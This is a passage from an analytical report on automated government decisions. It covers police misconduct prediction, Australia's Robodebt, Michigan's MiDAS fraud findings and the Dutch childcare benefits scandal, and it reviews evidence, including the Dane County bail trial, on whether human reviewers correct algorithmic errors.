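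In *Brownfield v. City of Yakima* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled for Yakima, Washington, which had ordered a police officer to undergo examinations after several emotional outbursts. The court accepted that a police department needn't wait for an officer's work to decline before ordering an examination, but it required significant evidence that would lead a reasonable person to ask whether he could still do the job. The city had evidence of specific incidents. A department whose only evidence was a high score from a computer would have a much weaker case, particularly if the score predicted misconduct rather than illness.

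### Predicting which officers will get into trouble

Police departments have used early-warning systems for decades. The simplest flag an officer who passes a fixed threshold, such as three complaints in a year, and a supervisor then reviews the case. Newer systems use machine learning to combine many more facts from an officer's record. Researchers who built one with the police in Charlotte, North Carolina, reported in 2016 that it flagged about 12% more of the officers who went on to have serious incidents than the department's existing system did, with about 32% fewer false alarms.

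Greg Stoddard, Dylan Fitzpatrick and Jens Ludwig found in *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024) that misconduct by Chicago police officers is partly predictable. The predicted risk wasn't just a result of errors in the data or of more active officers attracting more complaints. This answers a common objection from police unions that such systems punish hard work. Many officers at risk of misconduct on duty also had a higher risk of misconduct off duty, which suggests that some of them may need help with problems in their own lives.

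Machine learning predicted misconduct better than a count of past complaints did, but the count was cheaper and still useful. The researchers estimated that using the count to choose officers for preventive help would have an infinite "marginal value of public funds." This measure divides a program's benefits by its net cost to the government, and it is infinite when the program produces benefits and at least pays for itself. For example, a city that spent $1 million on coaching and avoided $2 million in legal settlements would save $1 million overall. The estimate is a good argument for trying such a program, but it holds only if the city has a form of help that works.

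Predicted risk is a much weaker argument for firing people. Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan (2021) used Chicago data to estimate that replacing the 10% of officers predicted to be riskiest with officers of ordinary risk would have reduced use of force by only about 4% to 6% over ten years.

A hypothetical example illustrates these limits of prediction. Suppose a department has 10,000 officers, and 200 of them will commit serious misconduct in the next two years. Software flags 300 officers who turn out to be five times as likely as the average officer to do so. Even with that impressive result, the software would correctly flag only 30 officers. It would wrongly flag 270 and miss 170 who commit serious misconduct.

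### Whether the score itself does harm

If a flag leads only to a conversation with a sergeant, the chance to help 30 officers easily justifies 270 unneeded conversations. A compulsory psychological evaluation is far harder on officers, including those it finds fit. The department may take away an officer's gun and patrol duties until the results come back, which can mean lost overtime and gossip. The officer may have to discuss private medical history with a stranger chosen by the employer, and refusing to attend can be grounds for dismissal.

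Courts have become more willing to recognize such harms. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the police department transferred a sergeant out of its intelligence division. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular weekday schedule and take-home car. The Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a transfer as discriminatory need only show some harm to the terms or conditions of her job, not significant harm. The case was about discrimination rather than AI, but an officer put on desk duty because of a score could point to similar losses.

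If a federal agency's software automatically ordered evaluations for its highest-scoring officers, the use should count as high-impact under Vought's definition, because the order is binding and the score would be its main justification. If a supervisor instead read the officer's file, found three recent outbursts and ordered the evaluation because of them, the score would probably not be a principal basis.

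City departments aren't subject to M-25-21, but they could borrow this distinction. A city could use software to flag officers for a sergeant to check on, but let only a supervisor order an evaluation, and require the supervisor to cite specific incidents. The disability law already expects employers to have that kind of evidence. Long Beach may have to bargain with its police union before using AI to evaluate officers, and the union could also ask that officers be able to see what raised their scores.

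## Benefits and debts: Robodebt, Michigan and the Dutch childcare scandal

A police officer flagged by software usually has a union to help her fight a wrong decision, but someone accused of owing the government money may get only a letter and a deadline. During the 2010s, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all pursued large numbers of people for benefits they had supposedly received by mistake or fraud. All three governments used software, but their officials played different roles. Australia's program could issue a debt without an official looking at it, and Michigan's could find someone guilty of fraud, while Dutch officials made the decisions themselves.

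### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's fortnightly earnings, which recipients report to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits. The tax office instead held the total that an employer had paid a person over a period of employment, often a year.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a judgment approving a class action settlement, describes how the program known as Robodebt worked from July 2015 to November 2019. Software spread that total evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person got a letter asking them to confirm or update their income. If they didn't send enough evidence by the deadline, the software treated the average as correct and issued a debt.

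Suppose a fruit packer is listed as a company's employee all year but works only during the harvest. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. In each of the other 13, she earns nothing and receives A$500 in benefits. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

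| Each fortnight outside the harvest | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software would charge her A$5,850, although she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. At first, it could also add a 10% recovery fee if she didn't respond.

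Richard Glenn, then Australia's acting ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017) that Centrelink billed a casual security guard, whom he calls Mr S, for a debt of A$3,777.43 relating to work he had done about five years earlier. His employer had closed and he had no payslips. After he asked for a reassessment and updated his earnings, the debt fell to zero.

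Before Robodebt, Centrelink's data matching turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated roughly 20,000 of them and could demand records from employers. Under Robodebt, officers stopped using that power, and people had to find the evidence themselves. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times as many as before.

Officials mostly became involved when someone complained. Ms D told Glenn's office that she had asked for a reassessment online and received a text at 2 a.m. upholding her debt of A$2,203.24. A specialist later read her payslips and cut the debt to A$332.21. An official with only the tax total and her own reports could not have made this correction, because neither showed when she had earned the money.

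### What Australia has paid and what it has changed

Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. By the end of May 2017, an administrative tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither appealed those decisions to a court nor stopped the program. It did not concede the point until November 2019, in a test case.

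By then Robodebt had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. The government promised refunds and agreed to pay another A$112 million. Murphy called the program "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

In July 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three suicides (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*). It also concluded that removing "the human element" was a key factor in the harm (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). The inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the plaintiffs appealed. The government then agreed to pay a further A$475 million, bringing total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people will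 share the new money, which the government was due to pay before the end of 2026 (AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

The law has been slower to change. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published algorithms. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. The government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. But an official review in October 2025 found that only 4 of the 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

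In 2026, the government asked the attorney-general to develop the framework. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that a separate government bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" about disability support, including decisions that involve discretion. By contrast, a bill introduced in September by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, would generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgments, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

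### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared what workers and employers had reported. If the two didn't match, it sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account that the worker had stopped checking after finding a job. A late reply or the wrong answer could lead to a finding of fraud with no agency employee involved.

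Fraud requires intent, and the state could penalize it by demanding the benefits back plus four times that amount. A worker with a supposed overpayment of $2,000 would therefore owe $10,000 before interest. The data were also unreliable. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records showing that the system often lacked information it needed because of a problem with importing data.

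Michigan's state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). That figure could overstate the error rate, since innocent people are more likely to appeal. But the agency later reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed and reversed about 44,000, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Some of those people may still have received too much in benefits because of an honest mistake, which isn't fraud.

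The best-known figure, 93%, is the agency's own error rate for about 22,000 findings that the software made alone. The agency put the rate at 44% for about 31,000 findings that involved an employee. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so human involvement doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap. Even so, employee involvement is a very weak safeguard if 44% of the resulting fraud findings are wrong. Employees could see the mismatch and any reply to the questionnaire, but they often couldn't see the missing data that would have explained the mismatch.

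The agency said that, starting in the fall of 2015, staff would check the software's findings. That year, workers filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The state then settled for $20 million. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and waited nearly nine years for the settlement. The agency has hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

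Michigan's legislature has since reserved fraud decisions to human judgment. State law forbids the agency to find fraud based solely on a discrepancy that a computer identified. An employee or agent must also examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. The second requirement is much stronger than the first because it specifies what the person must look for.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

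The Dutch government pays working parents a benefit in advance to cover part of their childcare costs. From 2013, the tax administration scored new claims for risk using a model trained on earlier ones. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that having a nationality other than Dutch raised a claim's score, and that the officials received no explanation for a high score.

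What happened next depended mostly on rules that people had written and applied. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare bill. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the entire benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't document the last €200 of her share might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan.

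Some families came under suspicion without the model. In 2014, a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents because they used the same childminding agency. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule behind the harsh repayments until October 2019.

A parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly for using nationality to assess risk. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each victim was entitled to at least €30,000 and relief from many debts. Many also claimed for larger losses, such as a home or a business, and the government expected to keep settling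 those claims into 2027.

### The same rules carried out by hand

To separate the harm done by automation from the harm done by policy, it helps to ask what would have happened if employees had followed the same rules without the software.

Glenn reports that in the year before Australia's online system was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. People who responded could at least speak to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. But a debt based only on averaging was unlawful whether an employee or the system calculated it.

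Automation made the unlawful policy far bigger. At the old pace, the reviews planned for a single year would have taken about 39 years. Requiring an official to decide each debt would probably have protected many people just by slowing the process, unless the government had hired more staff or let officials sign debts in bulk. A rule about evidence would have protected more people. Under the court's declaration in the class action, a debt is invalid if it rests solely on averaged tax data, with nothing else to suggest that the person earned a steady income. This is a kind of sole basis test, but it applies to officials as well as software.

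Human review has limits too. The tribunal got the law right, but the government treated each decision as a ruling on one debt, so it didn't help the next person who got a letter. Dismissed camera tickets had the same limitation.

Automation caused more of the harm in Michigan. The law already required intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of intent. An employee who had to find such evidence would have rejected many of the accusations, so Michigan's current rule would probably have prevented much of the damage. It wouldn't have reduced the penalties, which the legislature set.

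In the Netherlands, reserving the decision to humans would have changed almost nothing, since officials were already making it. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of families fairer, but the selected families would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule. Officials who thought the rule was cruel had little room to depart from it until the court changed its position.

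### Letting software approve but not refuse

All three governments harmed people by taking money from them. A narrower reservation would let software approve claims but require a person to make any decision to refuse, reduce or reclaim a benefit.

The main argument for this is that when software wrongly approves a $400 payment, all taxpayers share the cost, but when it wrongly refuses one, a single family may miss the rent. Refused applicants are also owed reasons and may want to dispute them, while approved applicants don't need a hearing. Automatic approval gets money to people faster and leaves officials more time for doubtful cases.

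The argument is weaker outside benefits. Wrongly approving a childcare license could put children in danger. Where the number of places is fixed, as in public housing, approving one family can mean turning away another.

A refusal can also be hard to define. In November 2025, Australia mandated a tool that sorts older people into care funding levels, based on information that human assessors collect. iTnews reports that people whose health had worsened asked for reassessment and were placed at lower levels, and that assessors couldn't override the result. The department had received 834 requests for internal review. A bill that has passed the Senate would require the tool to support the assessors' professional judgment, not replace it. These people still get some funding, but someone who needs a daily visit and gets one a week has mostly been refused. A rule should therefore treat any award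 below what the person asked for, or already had, as a refusal.

### Two programs that approve automatically

Canada's immigration department has used software in roughly this way since 2018 for visitor visa applications from abroad. The software sorts applications using rules drawn partly from officers' past decisions. It can approve a straightforward applicant's eligibility, which includes having enough money for the trip and a good reason to return home. An officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record before issuing the visa. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer reviews the eligibility of every applicant it doesn't approve.

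This protects applicants from automatic refusal, but it can still treat groups unequally. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply from each of two countries, and the software approves 800 from one and 300 from the other. If officers wrongly refuse 5% of the qualified people they review, they will turn away 10 from the first country and 35 from the second. The department would need to compare approval rates as well as refusals to find the problem.

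Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, handles renewals similarly. A state must first try to confirm that a person still qualifies by using data it can already get, such as wage records. If it can, coverage continues and the person doesn't have to do anything. If it can't, the state must ask the person for the missing information and allow time to reply before it can end coverage.

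In 2023, federal officials discovered that systems in 29 states and Washington, DC, had been checking the eligibility of whole households instead of individuals. A child could qualify under a higher income limit and still lose coverage because the software couldn't confirm a parent's eligibility. Nearly half a million people, many of them children, were to get their coverage back.

States can also end someone's Medicaid coverage over an unreturned form without a caseworker deciding that the person is ineligible. In the round of renewals that began in 2023, about 69% of the people who lost coverage lost it for procedural reasons like this. Some had presumably found other insurance, but others still qualified. Robodebt and MiDAS also treated a failure to reply as an answer, as cities do with unpaid camera fines. A rule that reserves refusals for human officials should cover people who don't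 reply, and it should require the official to try another way of reaching them or look for the missing information.

### When a wrong approval becomes a debt

The best objection to automatic approval is that people may later have to repay money they have already spent on food and rent, so an early refusal might be kinder.

Michigan's experience during the pandemic supports the objection. The state's unemployment agency overpaid an estimated $3.9 billion in pandemic-related claims, according to WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). The agency's leaders had warned the governor's office in April 2020 that paying quickly risked overpaying. The state eventually waived much of the debt, but in 2025 it agreed to pay $55 million to settle a lawsuit over its efforts to collect from people who disputed what they owed.

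Slower approval would also have done harm, because millions of people had just lost their jobs. A better response is to decide in advance who pays for a mistake. If applicants told the truth and the agency misread the rules, they should usually keep the money. If they lied, an official who has examined the evidence can demand it back. Agencies should also check a random sample of automatic approvals soon after making them, because people who are overpaid have little reason to complain. An error that lasts two weeks might leave someone owing $300, but after two years the debt could reach $15,600.

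The recovery of old debts also needs a time limit. In 2016, parliament removed a six-year limit on Australia's power to recover benefit debts in court, and the royal commission recommended restoring it. Mr S could not get payslips from a company that no longer existed, and an official reviewing his case might not have found them either.

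## Does human review correct the machine? The Dane County trial and other experiments

Michigan now requires a state employee to examine the facts before it accuses anyone of unemployment fraud. Like many rules that reserve decisions to people, this one depends on the employee noticing when the software is wrong. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that people usually miss such errors. Researchers have tested whether judges, child welfare workers, civil servants and law students catch them, with mixed results.

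### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks all three approaches fail.

A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding nominal human involvement. It also doesn't cover most of the controversial cases, since a person usually already makes the final decision when software is used for bail or child welfare.

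Discretion helps only if people know when to overrule the software, and Green cites many studies in which they don't. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often make the opposite mistake by overriding recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

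No policy that calls for meaningful involvement defines it. The policies usually call for a reviewer who can overrule the software, understands how it works and weighs all the evidence. But explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

Green's second objection is that these rules make bad software look safe and shift the blame when it fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the vendors responsible for putting the system into use.

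Green also criticizes *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score must change some sentences to improve sentencing, and is useless if it can't change any. Letting a score inform a decision without determining it avoids this contradiction, but the judge must still notice when the record calls for a different result.

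### Making the agency prove that review works

Green wants agencies to justify each important use of software in writing before they start, and he wants the public or an elected body to approve it. He opposes both letting software decide alone and banning it everywhere.

The agency would first have to show that the use is appropriate. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the technology became. For other uses, appropriateness would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the tool. A reliable tool could make most decisions that need little discretion, and an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In cases between these, people would decide by default, and software could help only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

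The agency would then have to test people and the software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. Green assumes that human review doesn't work until someone shows that it does.

One reply is that officials working without software have never had to meet this standard. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will misbehave before trial, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. An agency that waits for proof leaves those mistakes in place. Green answers that an agency can reject a tool and still try other reforms.

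In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many reasons besides catching errors, such as treating people with dignity or having someone to hold responsible. A reviewer who catches few errors might still serve those purposes, which is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but a reviewer's presence is not a good reason to trust bad software.

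### Early results with language models

Most of the studies Green relied on tested risk scores and other older tools. A language model can also give reasons and point to evidence, which might make its work easier to check.

The most encouraging recent test concerns default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted one. They found that human review without AI had missed many problems. In 4% of the cases, major defects should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% called for a smaller judgment, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting first.

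The researchers then built an assistant that compares a case file with a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. They tested it on 66 law students. It helped most with requirements that took a long search through the documents, cutting errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so a busy clerk might check the citations less carefully.

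Language models have done less well when the task calls for professional judgment. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency to test whether models could track families' progress from caseworkers' notes. The models detected some signs of progress or delay, but they missed changes that took social work training to recognize, in the cases where caseworkers most wanted help.

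Among serving officials, the police supervisors who approved AI-assisted reports as often as others, despite rating them as less accurate, are a warning.

These three tasks differ from each other, and none resembles a bail hearing. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the papers they reviewed on AI in public administration had conclusions broader than the system studied could support. The larger trials that follow tested a simple formula, so they are better evidence of how officials respond to a number than to a persuasive paragraph.

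### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person must post cash bail or can leave on a signature bond, which requires no money up front. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to help with this decision. It uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a higher risk of violence. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

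From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner the PSA in a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The lawyers on both sides saw it too. The researchers then followed the cases for two years.

Commissioners did respond to the scores, according to a summary of the final results in Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. The drop was mostly a shift to low bail, as the share of these people with bail of $500 or less rose from 19% to 30%.

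But the new decisions had no detectable effect on outcomes. About 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group were accused of a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The scores didn't separate people well, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of people would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have helped in only about one case in 20.

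### Comparing the person, the score and the two together

If bail decisions hardly affect crime rates, those rates can't show whether the commissioner's judgments were more accurate than the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts mistakes, using interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The researchers counted two kinds of mistake. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble, which shows up in the records. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The records can't show this second mistake, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without cash bail.

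Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 56% of the people in the group without scores received signature bonds and stayed out of trouble, compared with 58% in the group with scores. An unknown share of all defendants, *q*, would have stayed out of trouble if given a signature bond. Random assignment should make *q* about the same in both groups. The share of defendants given bail unnecessarily is then *q* − 56% in the first group and *q* − 58% in the second. Whatever *q* is, the scores reduced that share by two points.

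Judging the PSA on its own is harder, because it never decided a case. Where it agreed with the commissioner, both were right or both were wrong, so those cases cancel out. Where it recommended cash and the commissioner chose a signature bond, the records show how the person behaved. That leaves the cases in which the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required cash, about 8% of the total. The researchers calculated the result under the best and worst assumptions about how those people would have behaved on a signature bond, which gave them a range.

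| PSA's recommendation and commissioner's decision | Commissioner didn't see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA chose cash, commissioner chose a bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA chose a bond, commissioner chose cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the PSA raised the commissioner's rate of agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. The commissioner required cash in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA, so it mostly changed who had to pay rather than how many people did.

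The commissioner made mistakes at about the same rate with and without the PSA, and the researchers found no sign that seeing it helped the commissioner choose when to overrule it. But decisions based on the PSA alone would have been worse than the commissioner's, because they would have required cash bail from many more people for whom it was unnecessary.

Which system is better depends partly on which mistake seems worse. In the 2025 *PNAS* version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the commissioner alone is preferable to the PSA alone if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the results are inconclusive. They did not find the PSA alone preferable at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

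This result partly contradicts Green, since a person free to overrule a harsh tool did better than the tool would have done alone. It also supports him, since the person did just as well without it. A county that compared human review only with the software would call this a success without noticing that it didn't need to buy the software.

The researchers also gave Llama 3, a 2024 language model, the facts behind the PSA, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioner did. Llama 3 had no access to the hearing, and current models are far more capable, so the test is weak evidence of what AI could do now.

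The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the interim analysis as one judge's track record, and another judge might have used the PSA better or worse. The design could also hide some of the effect, because a commissioner who sees scores in half of the cases may start to guess them in the rest, making the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges with different habits of this sort, since these can distort a trial's estimates.

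Dane County deserves credit for running the trial at all. Carlo Esqueda, chair of the county's justice council, said that without local testing a reform's results "may be unforeseen and unexpected" (Dane County Community Justice Council, *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study*, 2024). Yet the county didn't wait for the results. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that commissioners would get the PSA for every eligible person in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

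Green's rule would have forbidden that. But the trial took more than six years, and a vendor might replace a language model several times in that period. An agency that wants evidence about the software it uses will need faster tests as well.

### The same score in Utah

The same research group ran a similar trial in four Utah counties, where the PSA made judges more lenient overall. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests there. Utah judges made the first decision without hearing from a lawyer or the defendant. They worked from a paper file, usually just the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record the judge looked up.

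The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges released 18.3% of people that way without the PSA and 23.6% with it. In the group with the PSA, they still required cash bail from 46.1% of all people against its recommendation.

The more harm cash bail does, the stronger the case that the extra releases with the PSA were an improvement. Imai and his coauthors also object that the PSA predicts what people will do if released, but not whether bail would change their behavior. Suppose two people both have high scores. One would commit a new crime with or without bail, while the other would obey the law to avoid losing the money. Bail prevents a crime only in the second case, but the score doesn't show which person is which.

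In both places, officials moved toward the PSA's recommendation but still overruled it often. This fits the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges seem to rubber-stamp recommendations less than many people fear, so the bigger question is whether they overrule the right ones.

### Who overrules well

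Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether human review corrects the machine in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions in a large American city. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare judges who saw similar defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of that group chose no better than chance. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to one dramatic fact.

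An average can hide differences in how well people override the machine. If nine people in an office usually made decisions worse by overriding it and one usually made them better, letting all ten override would lower accuracy, but banning overrides would lose the one person's good corrections. An office that tracked each person's results could train the nine or send the hard cases to the one.

Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of those judges. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, with the help of a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers didn't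 know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could read the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found another benefit in the same county. Following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children. The workers reduced it to 9 points. The smaller gap contradicts the idea that human discretion always adds bias, though it doesn't prove that the workers chose the right families.

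Officials can also accept advice selectively. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people got advice about which schoolteacher should lose a contract. The first two, with 605 and 904 participants, found no automation bias: people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. But in the second, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither problem. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination. If so, reviewers could become less careful as memory of the scandal fades.

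The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

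This is a problem for reserved decisions because a reviewer who once raised the software's accuracy may begin to lower it as the software improves. Most of these experiments came before current language models, but the reason is partly arithmetic, so the problem may apply to those models too.

### An illustrative example: when review adds errors

Suppose an agency uses a tool that errs in 10% of cases. A reviewer looks at every result, fixes 20% of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct results. These rates are invented, but they aren't outlandish. In 1,000 cases:

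| | Tool alone | Tool and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors that remain | 100 | 80 |
| Correct results wrongly overturned | 0 | 45 |
| Total errors | 100 | 125 |

The error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. The reviewer leaves correct results alone 95% of the time, but there are nine correct results for every error, so the few bad overrides add more errors than the reviewer fixes.

Review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer fixes more than they create. Here the reviewer creates 45, so they would have to fix more than 45 of the tool's 100 errors. If they overturned only 1% of correct results, fixing more than 9 would be enough.

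| Tool's error rate | Fix rate needed if reviewer overturns 5% of correct results | Fix rate needed if reviewer overturns 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2% | Impossible | 49% |

If a tool errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error but overturns 5% of correct results will still increase the number of errors. Errors also get harder to catch as they become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a target, as airport screeners do. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

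The table counts every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. Suppose all 1,000 results are refusals of benefits. The reviewer then approves payments to 20 families who were wrongly refused and 45 who were rightly refused. The review is worth doing if a wrongful refusal is more than 2.25 times as bad as a wrongful payment, as it may well be when a family needs the money for rent. A rule that lets software approve claims but reserves refusals to a person therefore has an advantage over one that sends everything to review, because the reviewer's mistakes are mostly of the less harmful kind.

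### Time, and something to check against

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favorable view of AI. Many government offices add this kind of effort by letting officials accept a result with one click but requiring a written reason to reject it. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove the incentive to agree.

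More time doesn't help a reviewer much if they have nothing to compare the result with. The Allegheny workers had the phone call, and the best bail judges apparently had facts that the algorithm didn't. An inspector who has only the software's photo and summary of a porch has no independent information. The federal hiring memo's condition that an official independently review the record makes sense for this reason, but an agency still has to find out whether its officials can do it.

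A written explanation from the software doesn't reliably help people catch its mistakes. In a large experiment cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether those were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Jessica Bo and colleagues tested three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice, including a standing disclaimer, on 400 people. The methods made participants trust bad advice less, but generally didn't make them better at telling it from good advice.

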